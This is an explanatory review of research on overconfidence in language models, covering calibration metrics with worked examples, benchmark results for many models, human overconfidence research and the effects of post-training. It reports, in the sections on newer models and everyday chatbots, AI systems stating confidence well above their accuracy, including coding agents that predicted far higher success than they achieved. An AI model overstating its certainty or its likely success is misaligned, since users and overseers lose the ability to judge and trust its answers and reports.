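# Overconfidence in language-model decisions: the evidence, the timing of commitment and the limits of calibration training

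## What is overconfidence in a language model, and how is it measured?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one, and repeating. If a user asks it for the capital of Australia and how sure it is, it will produce an answer and a number for its confidence. Overconfidence is the amount by which that confidence exceeds the model's success rate. If a model gives 90% confidence to each answer in a set and 70% of them are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

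Overconfidence is a separate fault from being wrong. If two models both answer 90% of questions correctly, the one that gives its doubtful answers low confidence is far more useful, because a user can check those and leave the rest. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) make this comparison in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* and complain that developers rarely publish the information users need to compare models this way. They looked through the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks (standard test sets) but no measure of whether confidence matched accuracy, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

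### From base model to reasoning model

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it might follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual method, which combines supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example responses, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where it learns to produce responses that people prefer. Developers also add a chat template at this stage, a fixed format that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. Post-training makes the model easier to use but tends to make its confidence less accurate.

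A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, which can run to many pages, before its answer. It has usually been further trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version. The model produces several complete responses (rollouts) to the same problem, the program grades each one, and training makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. In the standard form, the reward depends on whether the answer is right, regardless of the model's confidence.

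### Three things called confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least three different measurements.

Stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalized confidence, is the probability of being right that a model gives when asked. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use a simple prompt from earlier work that asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct. Some researchers ask for a percentage, others for a label. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense offered seven labels from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to equally spaced numbers, so that "somewhat high" counted as 0.67. Measuring stated confidence requires no access to the model's internals, which is why ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, could use it on fifteen commercial models. However, the number is itself generated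 text, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues concede that it may partly reflect the framing of the prompt or the model's training to follow instructions.

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of the token "B". For a longer answer $y$ to a question $x$, the probabilities of the $T$ tokens multiply:

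$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a product of 0.36 and a length-adjusted score of 0.71. Both numbers depend on the answer's wording, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" split the probability even though they are equally true. A variant called P(True) partly avoids this problem by showing the model an answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading the probability of the token "true".

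These probabilities depend heavily on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang took five open models and four question sets, held each answer fixed, and changed only the text in front of it. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Across the twenty pairings of model and question set, the average score was below accuracy in eighteen cases with the bare question and above accuracy in all twenty with the original prompt, so the same answers from the same model can look underconfident or overconfident depending on the measurement. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, encountered a further problem with reasoning traces. Once a trace contains "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" becomes very probable at the end, whatever the quality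 of the reasoning.

To measure agreement among repeated samples, researchers run the model many times on one question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If seven of ten runs give Canberra, the confidence in Canberra is 70%. Free-form answers must first be grouped by meaning, since different sentences can mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a method that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reviews, puts two answers in the same group when each implies the other and then measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Sampling takes ten runs instead of one, and a model with a settled misconception will repeat it every time. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency does not guarantee correctness. Agreement can also be combined with stated confidence. In one test for *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors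 for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the researchers took the majority answer among several rollouts and averaged the confidence stated in the rollouts that reached it.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a claim that a model is overconfident is incomplete without the kind of confidence being specified. People who use a chat assistant normally see only its text, so stated confidence is the kind they see.

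### Calibration, discrimination and a worked example

The standard measures all need two inputs for each answer: a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $q$, a fraction $q$ are right:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = q) = q$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers and does not require high accuracy. A model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not reveal which answers are wrong. Discrimination is the separate ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the model's average confidence.

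Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Of the 60 answers it gives at 95% confidence, 42 are right. Of the 40 it gives at 70% confidence, 24 are right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 25 points |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points |
| All (average 85%) | 100 | 66 | 66% | 19 points |

The simplest measure is average confidence minus accuracy, which Michael and colleagues call overconfidence. Here it is 0.85 − 0.66 = 0.19. A negative value means underconfidence.

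**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the figure that papers report most often. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers $|B_m|$ in each bin out of $N$ in total:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

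In the example, ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.19. This equals the signed figure only because the model is overconfident in both groups. If 32 of the 40 less confident answers had been right, the model would have been underconfident on them by 10 points. ECE would still be 0.19, but the signed figure would fall to 0.11. A reliability diagram shows the direction of the error by plotting accuracy against confidence for each bin. Overconfident bins lie below the diagonal.

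ECE also depends on the bins. A bin from 90% to 100% might contain two equal groups of answers, one with 91% confidence and all correct, the other with 99% confidence and 82% correct. The bin averages 95% confidence and 91% accuracy, a gap of only 4 points, even though the first group is underconfident by 9 points and the second is overconfident by 17. How much this matters in practice varies. When Kim and Kang changed how they estimated ECE, the difference between stated and token-probability confidence changed by only 0.005 to 0.027, compared with 0.287 when they changed the text before the answer.

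**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 95% confidence contributes 0.0025 and a wrong one contributes 0.9025. At 70%, a right answer contributes 0.09 and a wrong one 0.49. The average over all 100 answers is (42 × 0.0025 + 18 × 0.9025 + 24 × 0.09 + 16 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.264.

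The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. This property also makes it attractive as a training reward. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on what the model states, and it is zero when $p = q$. The second term remains even with perfect calibration. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) calls the two components calibration and refinement. In the example, calibration is about 0.042 and refinement about 0.222. Refinement makes up most of the score because neither group of answers is close to all right or all wrong.

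This makes Brier scores awkward to compare across tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% each time. Five of their fifteen models scored worse. But a model that is right 66% of the time and states 66% every time has no calibration error, and it also scores worse than the baseline, at 0.224. A safer threshold for detecting miscalibration is 0.25, since stating 50% on everything guarantees that score. Any score above 0.25 must involve miscalibration. The model in the earlier example is above it, as is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst performer of the fifteen, at 0.367.

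**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

There are 66 × 34 = 2,244 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 42 × 16 = 672 pairs, and the two tie in 42 × 18 + 24 × 16 = 1,140. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (672 + 570) / 2,244 = 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense leave the tie rule out of their formula. Without it, the example would come out at 0.30, which would wrongly suggest that the model tends to be more confident in its wrong answers. Ties are common with stated confidence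 because models tend to give round numbers. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence values from ordinary chat models on one test were multiples of 5%.

Suppose the same model gives the same 100 answers but states 66% confidence in each. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 66%, so ECE is 0. Every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer is tied, so AUROC is 0.5. The confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the 34 errors. A low ECE on its own therefore proves little. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) and Finlay and colleagues both warn about this case.

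| What the model states | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 60 answers, 70% on 40 | 0.19 | 0.264 | 0.55 |
| 66% on every answer | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |
| 70% on the 60 answers, 60% on the 40 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.55 |
| 99% on every right answer, 80% on every wrong one | 0.28 | 0.218 | 1.00 |

Correcting the stated confidence levels from 95% and 70% to 70% and 60% removes all the calibration error but does not change AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. The model that states 99% or 80% has the worst ECE in the table, yet it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Its Brier score is close to that of the model that always states 66%, which cannot separate them at all, so even a proper scoring rule can give similar scores to very different models.

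Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as less useful for deployment than calibration, since it ignores whether stated confidence matches accuracy. That seems debatable, because someone who has graded a sample of answers can learn that this model's "80%" means "wrong" and interpret its scores accordingly, at least for similar questions. If a model gives every answer 66% confidence, its scores can't show which answers are wrong, even if 66% of them are correct.

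Researchers must also decide how to treat a response that contains no usable answer or number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues score it as a random guess at 25%, arguing that dropping it would make models that refuse the hard questions look better than they are. Michael and colleagues drop such responses, including 54 in which the model hedged with phrases like "maybe". Both choices are defensible, but they can produce different figures for the same behaviour.

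### When answering pays

Miscalibration does harm when somebody acts on it. Take a setting where a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$ points from answering, which is positive only when $p$ is above 75%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the general rule: if a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, answering pays only above confidence $t$. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 90% to a penalty of 9. (For 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

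With a threshold of 75%, the model in the worked example answers the 60 questions where it states 95% confidence and abstains on the 40 where it states 70%. If the 95% were accurate, its answers would earn an average of 0.80 points each, or 48 in total. In fact 42 are right and 18 are wrong, so it scores 42 − 3 × 18 = −12. A calibrated version would state 70% and 60% for the two groups, abstain on all 100 questions and score 0, which is 12 points higher.

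The loss depends on where the threshold falls. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the break-even is 50%, so both groups of answers are worth giving and the overconfidence does no harm. If a wrong answer loses 99 points, the break-even rises to 99%, and the model abstains even at its inflated 95%. Overconfidence leads to a bad decision only when the threshold lies between the true accuracy and the stated confidence, so a user cannot tell from a single ECE figure how much harm a model's overconfidence will do in a given task. The same arithmetic applies when the choice is between acting and asking a person first, as it often is for language-model agents.

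Most benchmarks set the threshold for answering at zero. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. These benchmarks give an overconfident model and a well-calibrated one the same score if their answers are the same.

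### Human overconfidence and the hard-easy effect

People are overconfident too, and psychologists were asking them how confident they were in each answer long before anyone asked language models. A 1977 study asked people questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how likely each answer was to be right, from 50% to 100%. Their confidence was systematically higher than their accuracy.

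Moore and Healy argued in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different things. Overestimation is thinking one has done better than one has, as when a student believes he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher than one does, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's belief is accurate. In the classic example, people give a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile, and the range contains the true figure less than half the time.

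Asking a model how sure it is of each answer measures a blend of overestimation and overprecision. The two coincide for a single question, because being too certain of an answer means overestimating the chance that it is right. Michael and colleagues, including Don Moore, acknowledge that their own study measures this blend. Separating the two would require asking the model, for example, how many of its fifty answers are right and how sure it is of that total. Such tests do not measure overplacement, because the model is not asked to compare itself with anyone else.

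The hard-easy effect is the tendency of people to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The pattern reverses for overplacement, with people tending to rank themselves too low on hard tasks and too high on easy ones. Suppose a student expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz and has only a vague sense afterwards of how it went. A sensible estimate will lie between 5 and the real score. If the quiz was hard and the real score is 2, the estimate will be too high on average; if the quiz was easy and the real score is 9, it will be too low. Moore and Healy show that this follows from ordinary probabilistic updating, so the effect need not involve vanity. Some psychologists treat much of the effect as a statistical artefact, partly because the scale is bounded and someone who gets everything right cannot be overconfident.

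Language models show the same pattern. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, which varies difficulty while keeping everything else the same. Eleven models were given a person's sex and minimum age, and each estimated the age at death and the probability that its estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Actuarial tables supplied the true probabilities. The models' average stated probability was 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year margin, where the true figure was 92.0%. The same models were therefore about 25 points overconfident at the narrow margin and 12 points underconfident at the wide one, so a comparison between two models given different tests may mostly reflect which test was harder.

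## How overconfident are language models?

In most tests, language models' stated confidence exceeds their accuracy, but the gap ranges from almost nothing to more than 70 percentage points, and on easy questions accuracy is often higher than stated confidence. In the broadest comparison, Michael and colleagues gave eleven models from 2024 and 2025 six sets of questions, including LifeEval. Average stated confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, a gap of 9 points.

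Most prompts asked for brief reasoning, then an answer and a probability between 0 and 1 that it was correct. On most multiple-choice questions, the models had to divide the probability among all the options. The researchers kept only the 6,298 questions to which all eleven models gave a usable reply. The table shows the eleven models' average results on each set.

| Question set | Task | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
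|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 995 | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 173 | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 86 | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Age at death | 751 | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 |
| HaluEval | Judging a ready-made answer | 1,790 | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four, so the average depends heavily on the mix of questions. BoolQ and HaluEval supply more than two-thirds of them, and both show overconfidence. A test made up of SciQ and SAT-EN alone would have produced the opposite headline about the same models. (Weighting the rows by number of questions gives about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the published averages, but the gap is still 9 points.)

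Unlike the others, HaluEval supplies the model with an answer and presents it as the model's own earlier answer. The model then estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Since 52% of the answers were true, a model that correctly identified every true and false answer would average 52% confidence. OpenAI's o3 averaged 54%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, so its confidence in the false answers must have averaged at least 91%.

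The LSAT-AR row, which uses puzzles from the American law school admission test, combines two groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 96% accuracy and 94% confidence. The other seven models averaged 37% accuracy and 78% confidence, and GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with a stated confidence of 86%. Accuracy is therefore 59 points lower in the second group, but confidence is only 16 points lower. Only 86 of the original 230 puzzles remained after filtering, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Difficulty also depends on the model, since puzzles that GPT-4o usually got wrong were easy for o3.

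### How much of the gap comes from difficulty?

The table alone can't show that question difficulty explains overconfidence, because both are measured using accuracy. A question set counts as hard when the models score badly on it, and a low score also increases overconfidence, measured as confidence minus accuracy. Some of the relationship would therefore appear even if confidence were random.

LifeEval avoids this circularity because actuarial tables fix the difficulty of each question in advance. For example, if a man has already reached 80, a good guess at his age at death is almost certain to fall within 20 years of the truth. If only a person's sex is known, even the best guess will probably miss by more than a year. Michael and colleagues define difficulty as 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess succeeds, and measure how quickly overconfidence rises with difficulty.

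Suppose a model makes near-optimal guesses but states the same confidence whatever the margin. Every point of accuracy it loses on harder questions then becomes a point of overconfidence, and the slope is 1. If its confidence falls exactly in step with its accuracy, the slope is 0. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty at all. The six models that the researchers class as chat models averaged 0.73 and the five reasoning models averaged 0.17. (Gemini 2.5 Flash is in the chat group but looks more like a reasoning model, with a slope of 0.19.)

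Michael and colleagues attribute part of the overall 9-point gap to difficulty. In their explanation, confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy that responds too weakly to difficulty. They add that a model may also lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing, which would produce a different kind of overconfidence.

Difficulty explains much less of the variation between models. On LifeEval, the eleven models had similar average success rates, between 48% and 55% against a best possible 57%, but their average confidence ranged from 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 80% for Claude Haiku 3. On HaluEval, where every model judged the same answers, average confidence ranged from 54% to 96%. The ranking also changes between tests. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly underconfident on LifeEval but the most overconfident model on HaluEval. A single overconfidence figure for a model would therefore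 be misleading even if the difficulty of the questions were held constant.

The reasoning models' good results on LifeEval might partly reflect memorization, because the actuarial tables are public. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for signs that they had memorized specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence in 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But it found strong evidence in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 responses, and that model still had an ECE of 0.04 and a slope of 0.18. GPT-4o, with no such responses, had an ECE of 0.085 and a slope of 0.60. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage, although a model could have memorized a value without mentioning it. Overconfidence and the hard-easy effect remained in the 4,188 responses that showed no sign of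 the tables.

### Showing the right answer among wrong ones

Another way to make a question easier is to include the right answer in the prompt. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tested nine models on three sets of factual questions. SimpleQA, the hardest set, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single clear answer. The 2,922 questions from FaVIQ are moderately difficult and derive from real people's searches for information. The 1,000 questions from TriviaQA are fairly easy.

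Each model answered every question twice and stated its confidence both times. It first answered without options, then chose from the right answer and three plausible wrong ones that GPT-4o mini had written. GPT-4o mini also graded the responses. On a SimpleQA question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, a model answered "Geoffrey Hinton" with 93% confidence, but the winner was Michio Sugeno.

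| Model and question set | Accuracy unaided | ECE unaided | Accuracy with options | ECE with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35% | 0.450 | 73% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o mini, SimpleQA | 8% | 0.750 | 47% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.810 | 44% | 0.361 |
| GPT-4o, FaVIQ | 56% | 0.315 | 81% | 0.036 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 90% | 0.071 | 96% | 0.083 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for all nine models on SimpleQA and FaVIQ, in some cases by a large amount. Chhikara presents the options as a way to reduce overconfidence in models. He took the idea from psychology, where researchers have found that people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives before deciding.

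But the options probably did not make the models more cautious. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On SimpleQA, this gives GPT-4o an average confidence of roughly 80% unaided and 77% with options, and GPT-4o mini 83% and 79%. Across all nine models, the estimate changes by at most about 9 points, while accuracy rises by 38 to 45 points. Calibration improved mainly because the task got easier. Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, and random guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. The models also almost stopped abstaining. Gemma 2 9B declined to answer 33% of SimpleQA questions unaided and 2% with options.

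The exception is TriviaQA, where ECE rose slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated their confidence on questions that were already easy, but that can't be the full explanation for GPT-4o. It got 95.6% of the questions right with options, and confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.045 of its ECE of 0.083. At least nearly half of the ECE must therefore come from underconfidence, as the hard-easy effect would predict.

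### Models from late 2025 and 2026

The models in these two studies are now fairly old. Some results for newer models show good calibration, and others show consistent underconfidence. In the fifteen-model test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, each model answered 200 unpublished four-option questions three times. The questions were divided equally into four types. The first three were spatial puzzles, calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer, and requests for exact words from well-known books. The fourth concerned facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

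Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Its confidence varied across the whole range, and its more confident answers were more often right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, and tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a confidence of either about 25% or at least 80% on nearly every question, and was severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, close to the best models, but one person's result can't be generalized to people as a whole.

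On the unknowable questions, the better models typically gave 25% as their confidence, which is right for a blind guess, but they were correct far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count this as underconfidence. It may equally mean that some wrong options were less plausible than the researchers intended, so the guesses weren't blind.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain the newer models' calibration either. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors on proof tasks of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.27 for Gemini 3. Claude Opus 4.5 was only 41% accurate, while Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model tested. If difficulty alone determined calibration, Claude Opus 4.5 should have had a larger error than Gemini 3.

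The newest models with usable figures are OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, which appear in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six labs. On the clean version of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with confidence of 90% or more. Its average confidence in them was 98.5%, and 82.9% were right. On the version with buried evidence, it gave 118 such answers, with average confidence of 98.4%, and 81.4% were right. Another five answers on that version had confidence between 60% and 89%, and only one was right, so its lower confidence, though rare, may have been a useful sign of error. Fable 5 spread its answers over more confidence levels. It was close to calibrated on the clean version and mildly overconfident on the one with buried evidence.

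A gap of 16 points in 123 answers is too large to be chance, but this is only one test, and GPT-5.6 Sol might do better on easier material. Newer models have also been tested on fewer questions, with thousands per model in the studies of 2024 and 2025 models but a couple of hundred or fewer for those of 2026. The evidence is still enough to show that overconfidence persists in frontier models, though not to the same degree in all of them. The gaps can be even wider on long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), coding agents predicted success rates of 61% to 77% and achieved 22% to 35%.

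### Chatbots in everyday use

Models in these tests have to give a number, which chatbot users rarely ask for. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examined ordinary answers instead. Staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

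Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. The failures were mostly outdated facts, missing caveats about differences between the UK's four nations, poor sourcing and answers that changed from day to day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news story about the test, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives examples of the failures. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly named the women's 2025 victory on some days but said 2022 on others. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

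Gemini made a subtler mistake about how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals and gave 12,210. The subtraction is right, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August. Readers can't tell from such an exact-looking figure that anything is uncertain.

None of the five criteria measures calibration, because none gives a confidence level for each answer. The transparency score comes closest, since it covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty. Consistency resembles agreement among repeated samples, and neither can detect a misconception that the chatbot repeats every time. If a chatbot alternates between answering 2025 and 2022 and sounds sure each time, its tone is probably overconfident, but a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages on different days.

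Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that answers came in the same confident tone whether they were right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet. If so, the tone lacks discrimination, meaning that it doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that states 66% confidence on every answer has the same defect. Researchers could test Morris's claim fairly easily by having readers rate how certain each answer sounds and comparing the ratings for right and wrong answers.

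### How people read a machine's certainty

People may also see confidence in a machine that hasn't expressed any. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) ran seven experiments in which people watched another person or an artificial agent make choices. In the first, 113 participants saw a person and a robot pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident each seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The same statistical rules generated both agents' accuracy and response times, yet the robot's average rating was 54.2 and the person's was 45.7. Faster responses also looked more confident. The difference between the robot and the person reappeared in a quiz about countries' populations, but not in a task that involved reading emotions from faces. In the last experiment, participants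 first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54%. When both then performed equally well, participants still rated the first as more confident, which suggests that the effect comes from beliefs about competence. These agents were robots and simple algorithms that never put their confidence into words, so applying the result to chatbots is an extrapolation. If the effect does carry over, a chatbot that doesn't state its confidence will still seem surer than a person giving the same answer. The result fits with a finding of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, described in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, that people follow wrong advice from automated systems partly because they miss signs of error and partly because they think the system's judgement is better than their own.

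## Why are chat models more overconfident than the models they are built from?

Chat models are post-trained versions of base models, whose token probabilities are often well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report that show the model's calibration before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely matched how often those options were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning.

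Researchers have proposed four causes: post-training as a whole, a bias towards the model's own answers, rewards that favour confidence or guessing, and particular components inside the model. All four could be true together, since training on a reward might create a bias that operates through a few components. Researchers tested own-answer bias, reward models and internal components by changing each one and measuring the effect on confidence. For post-training as a whole, they compared models before and after it. The claim that test grading encourages guessing is a theoretical argument without a training experiment.

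Kalai and colleagues also explain why base models tend to be calibrated in the first place. Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over real text $x$, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives to that text. Take the group $A$ of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose the model gives the group a total probability of 80%, but it makes up only 70% of real text. Scaling the group's probabilities down a little would then reduce the loss, and the rate at which the loss changes is exactly the size of the gap:

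$$\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$$

If pretraining has reached a minimum of its loss, the calibration gap must be close to zero. The gap is measured at a single threshold, so a small gap is a weaker guarantee than a low expected calibration error (ECE). Post-training optimizes other objectives, which do not necessarily keep the gap small.

A calibrated base model can still make things up. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. It may assign a suitably low probability to any one date, but it still produces a date.

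### Post-training and the chat format

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned (post-trained) versions of six open models, a small and a large one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects and gives four options per question. To separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt format, they ran each tuned model both with its chat template and with the plain prompt that the base model received.

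When confidence was measured from the probabilities of the answer tokens, the average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models with the plain prompt and 0.220 with the chat template. Most of the increase therefore came from tuning. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template, so the hard-easy effect can't explain the result.

The effect of tuning on calibration varies widely between models. Tuning added 2 points to the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B and 32 points to that of Gemma 3 4B, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the model or on its developer's training recipe.

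The researchers scored the probabilities of all four options, only one of which is right. The four probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so average confidence can't exceed average accuracy, and overconfidence in the simple sense used in earlier sections is impossible here. The higher ECE mostly means that the probabilities became too extreme, too high for the most probable option and too low for the others.

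Stated confidence has no such limit. In another test, the researchers presented each option in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was in that option. The table shows the average ECE over the six models. The last column is for the ownership test described below.

| Source of confidence | Base model | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format | Chat format, answer shown as the user's |
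|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | not tested |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Stated label | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Tuning made calibration worse on every measure. The base models were already badly calibrated when they had to state a percentage or choose a label, so their reputation for good calibration applies to their token probabilities. The effect of the chat template is also less consistent than the averages suggest. In six of the eighteen pairings of model and method, the tuned model had a lower ECE with the template than without it, although in one of the six the difference was negligible.

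The base and tuned versions differ only in post-training, so it is reasonable to conclude that post-training caused the change. We can't tell from this comparison which part was responsible, because developers combine training on example responses, human preferences and other rewards. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention one possible cause proposed in earlier work, preference collapse, in which optimizing for the preferred response lowers the probability of other answers that might also be correct.

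### Confidence in the model's own answers

The same researchers suspected that a chat model assigns higher confidence to an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. To test this, they put each answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They then asked for the model's confidence that the answer was right.

The models were more confident in the same answers when those answers appeared in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with stated percentages and 26.8 with labels. It again varied a lot by model. With stated percentages, the assistant's turn raised confidence by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

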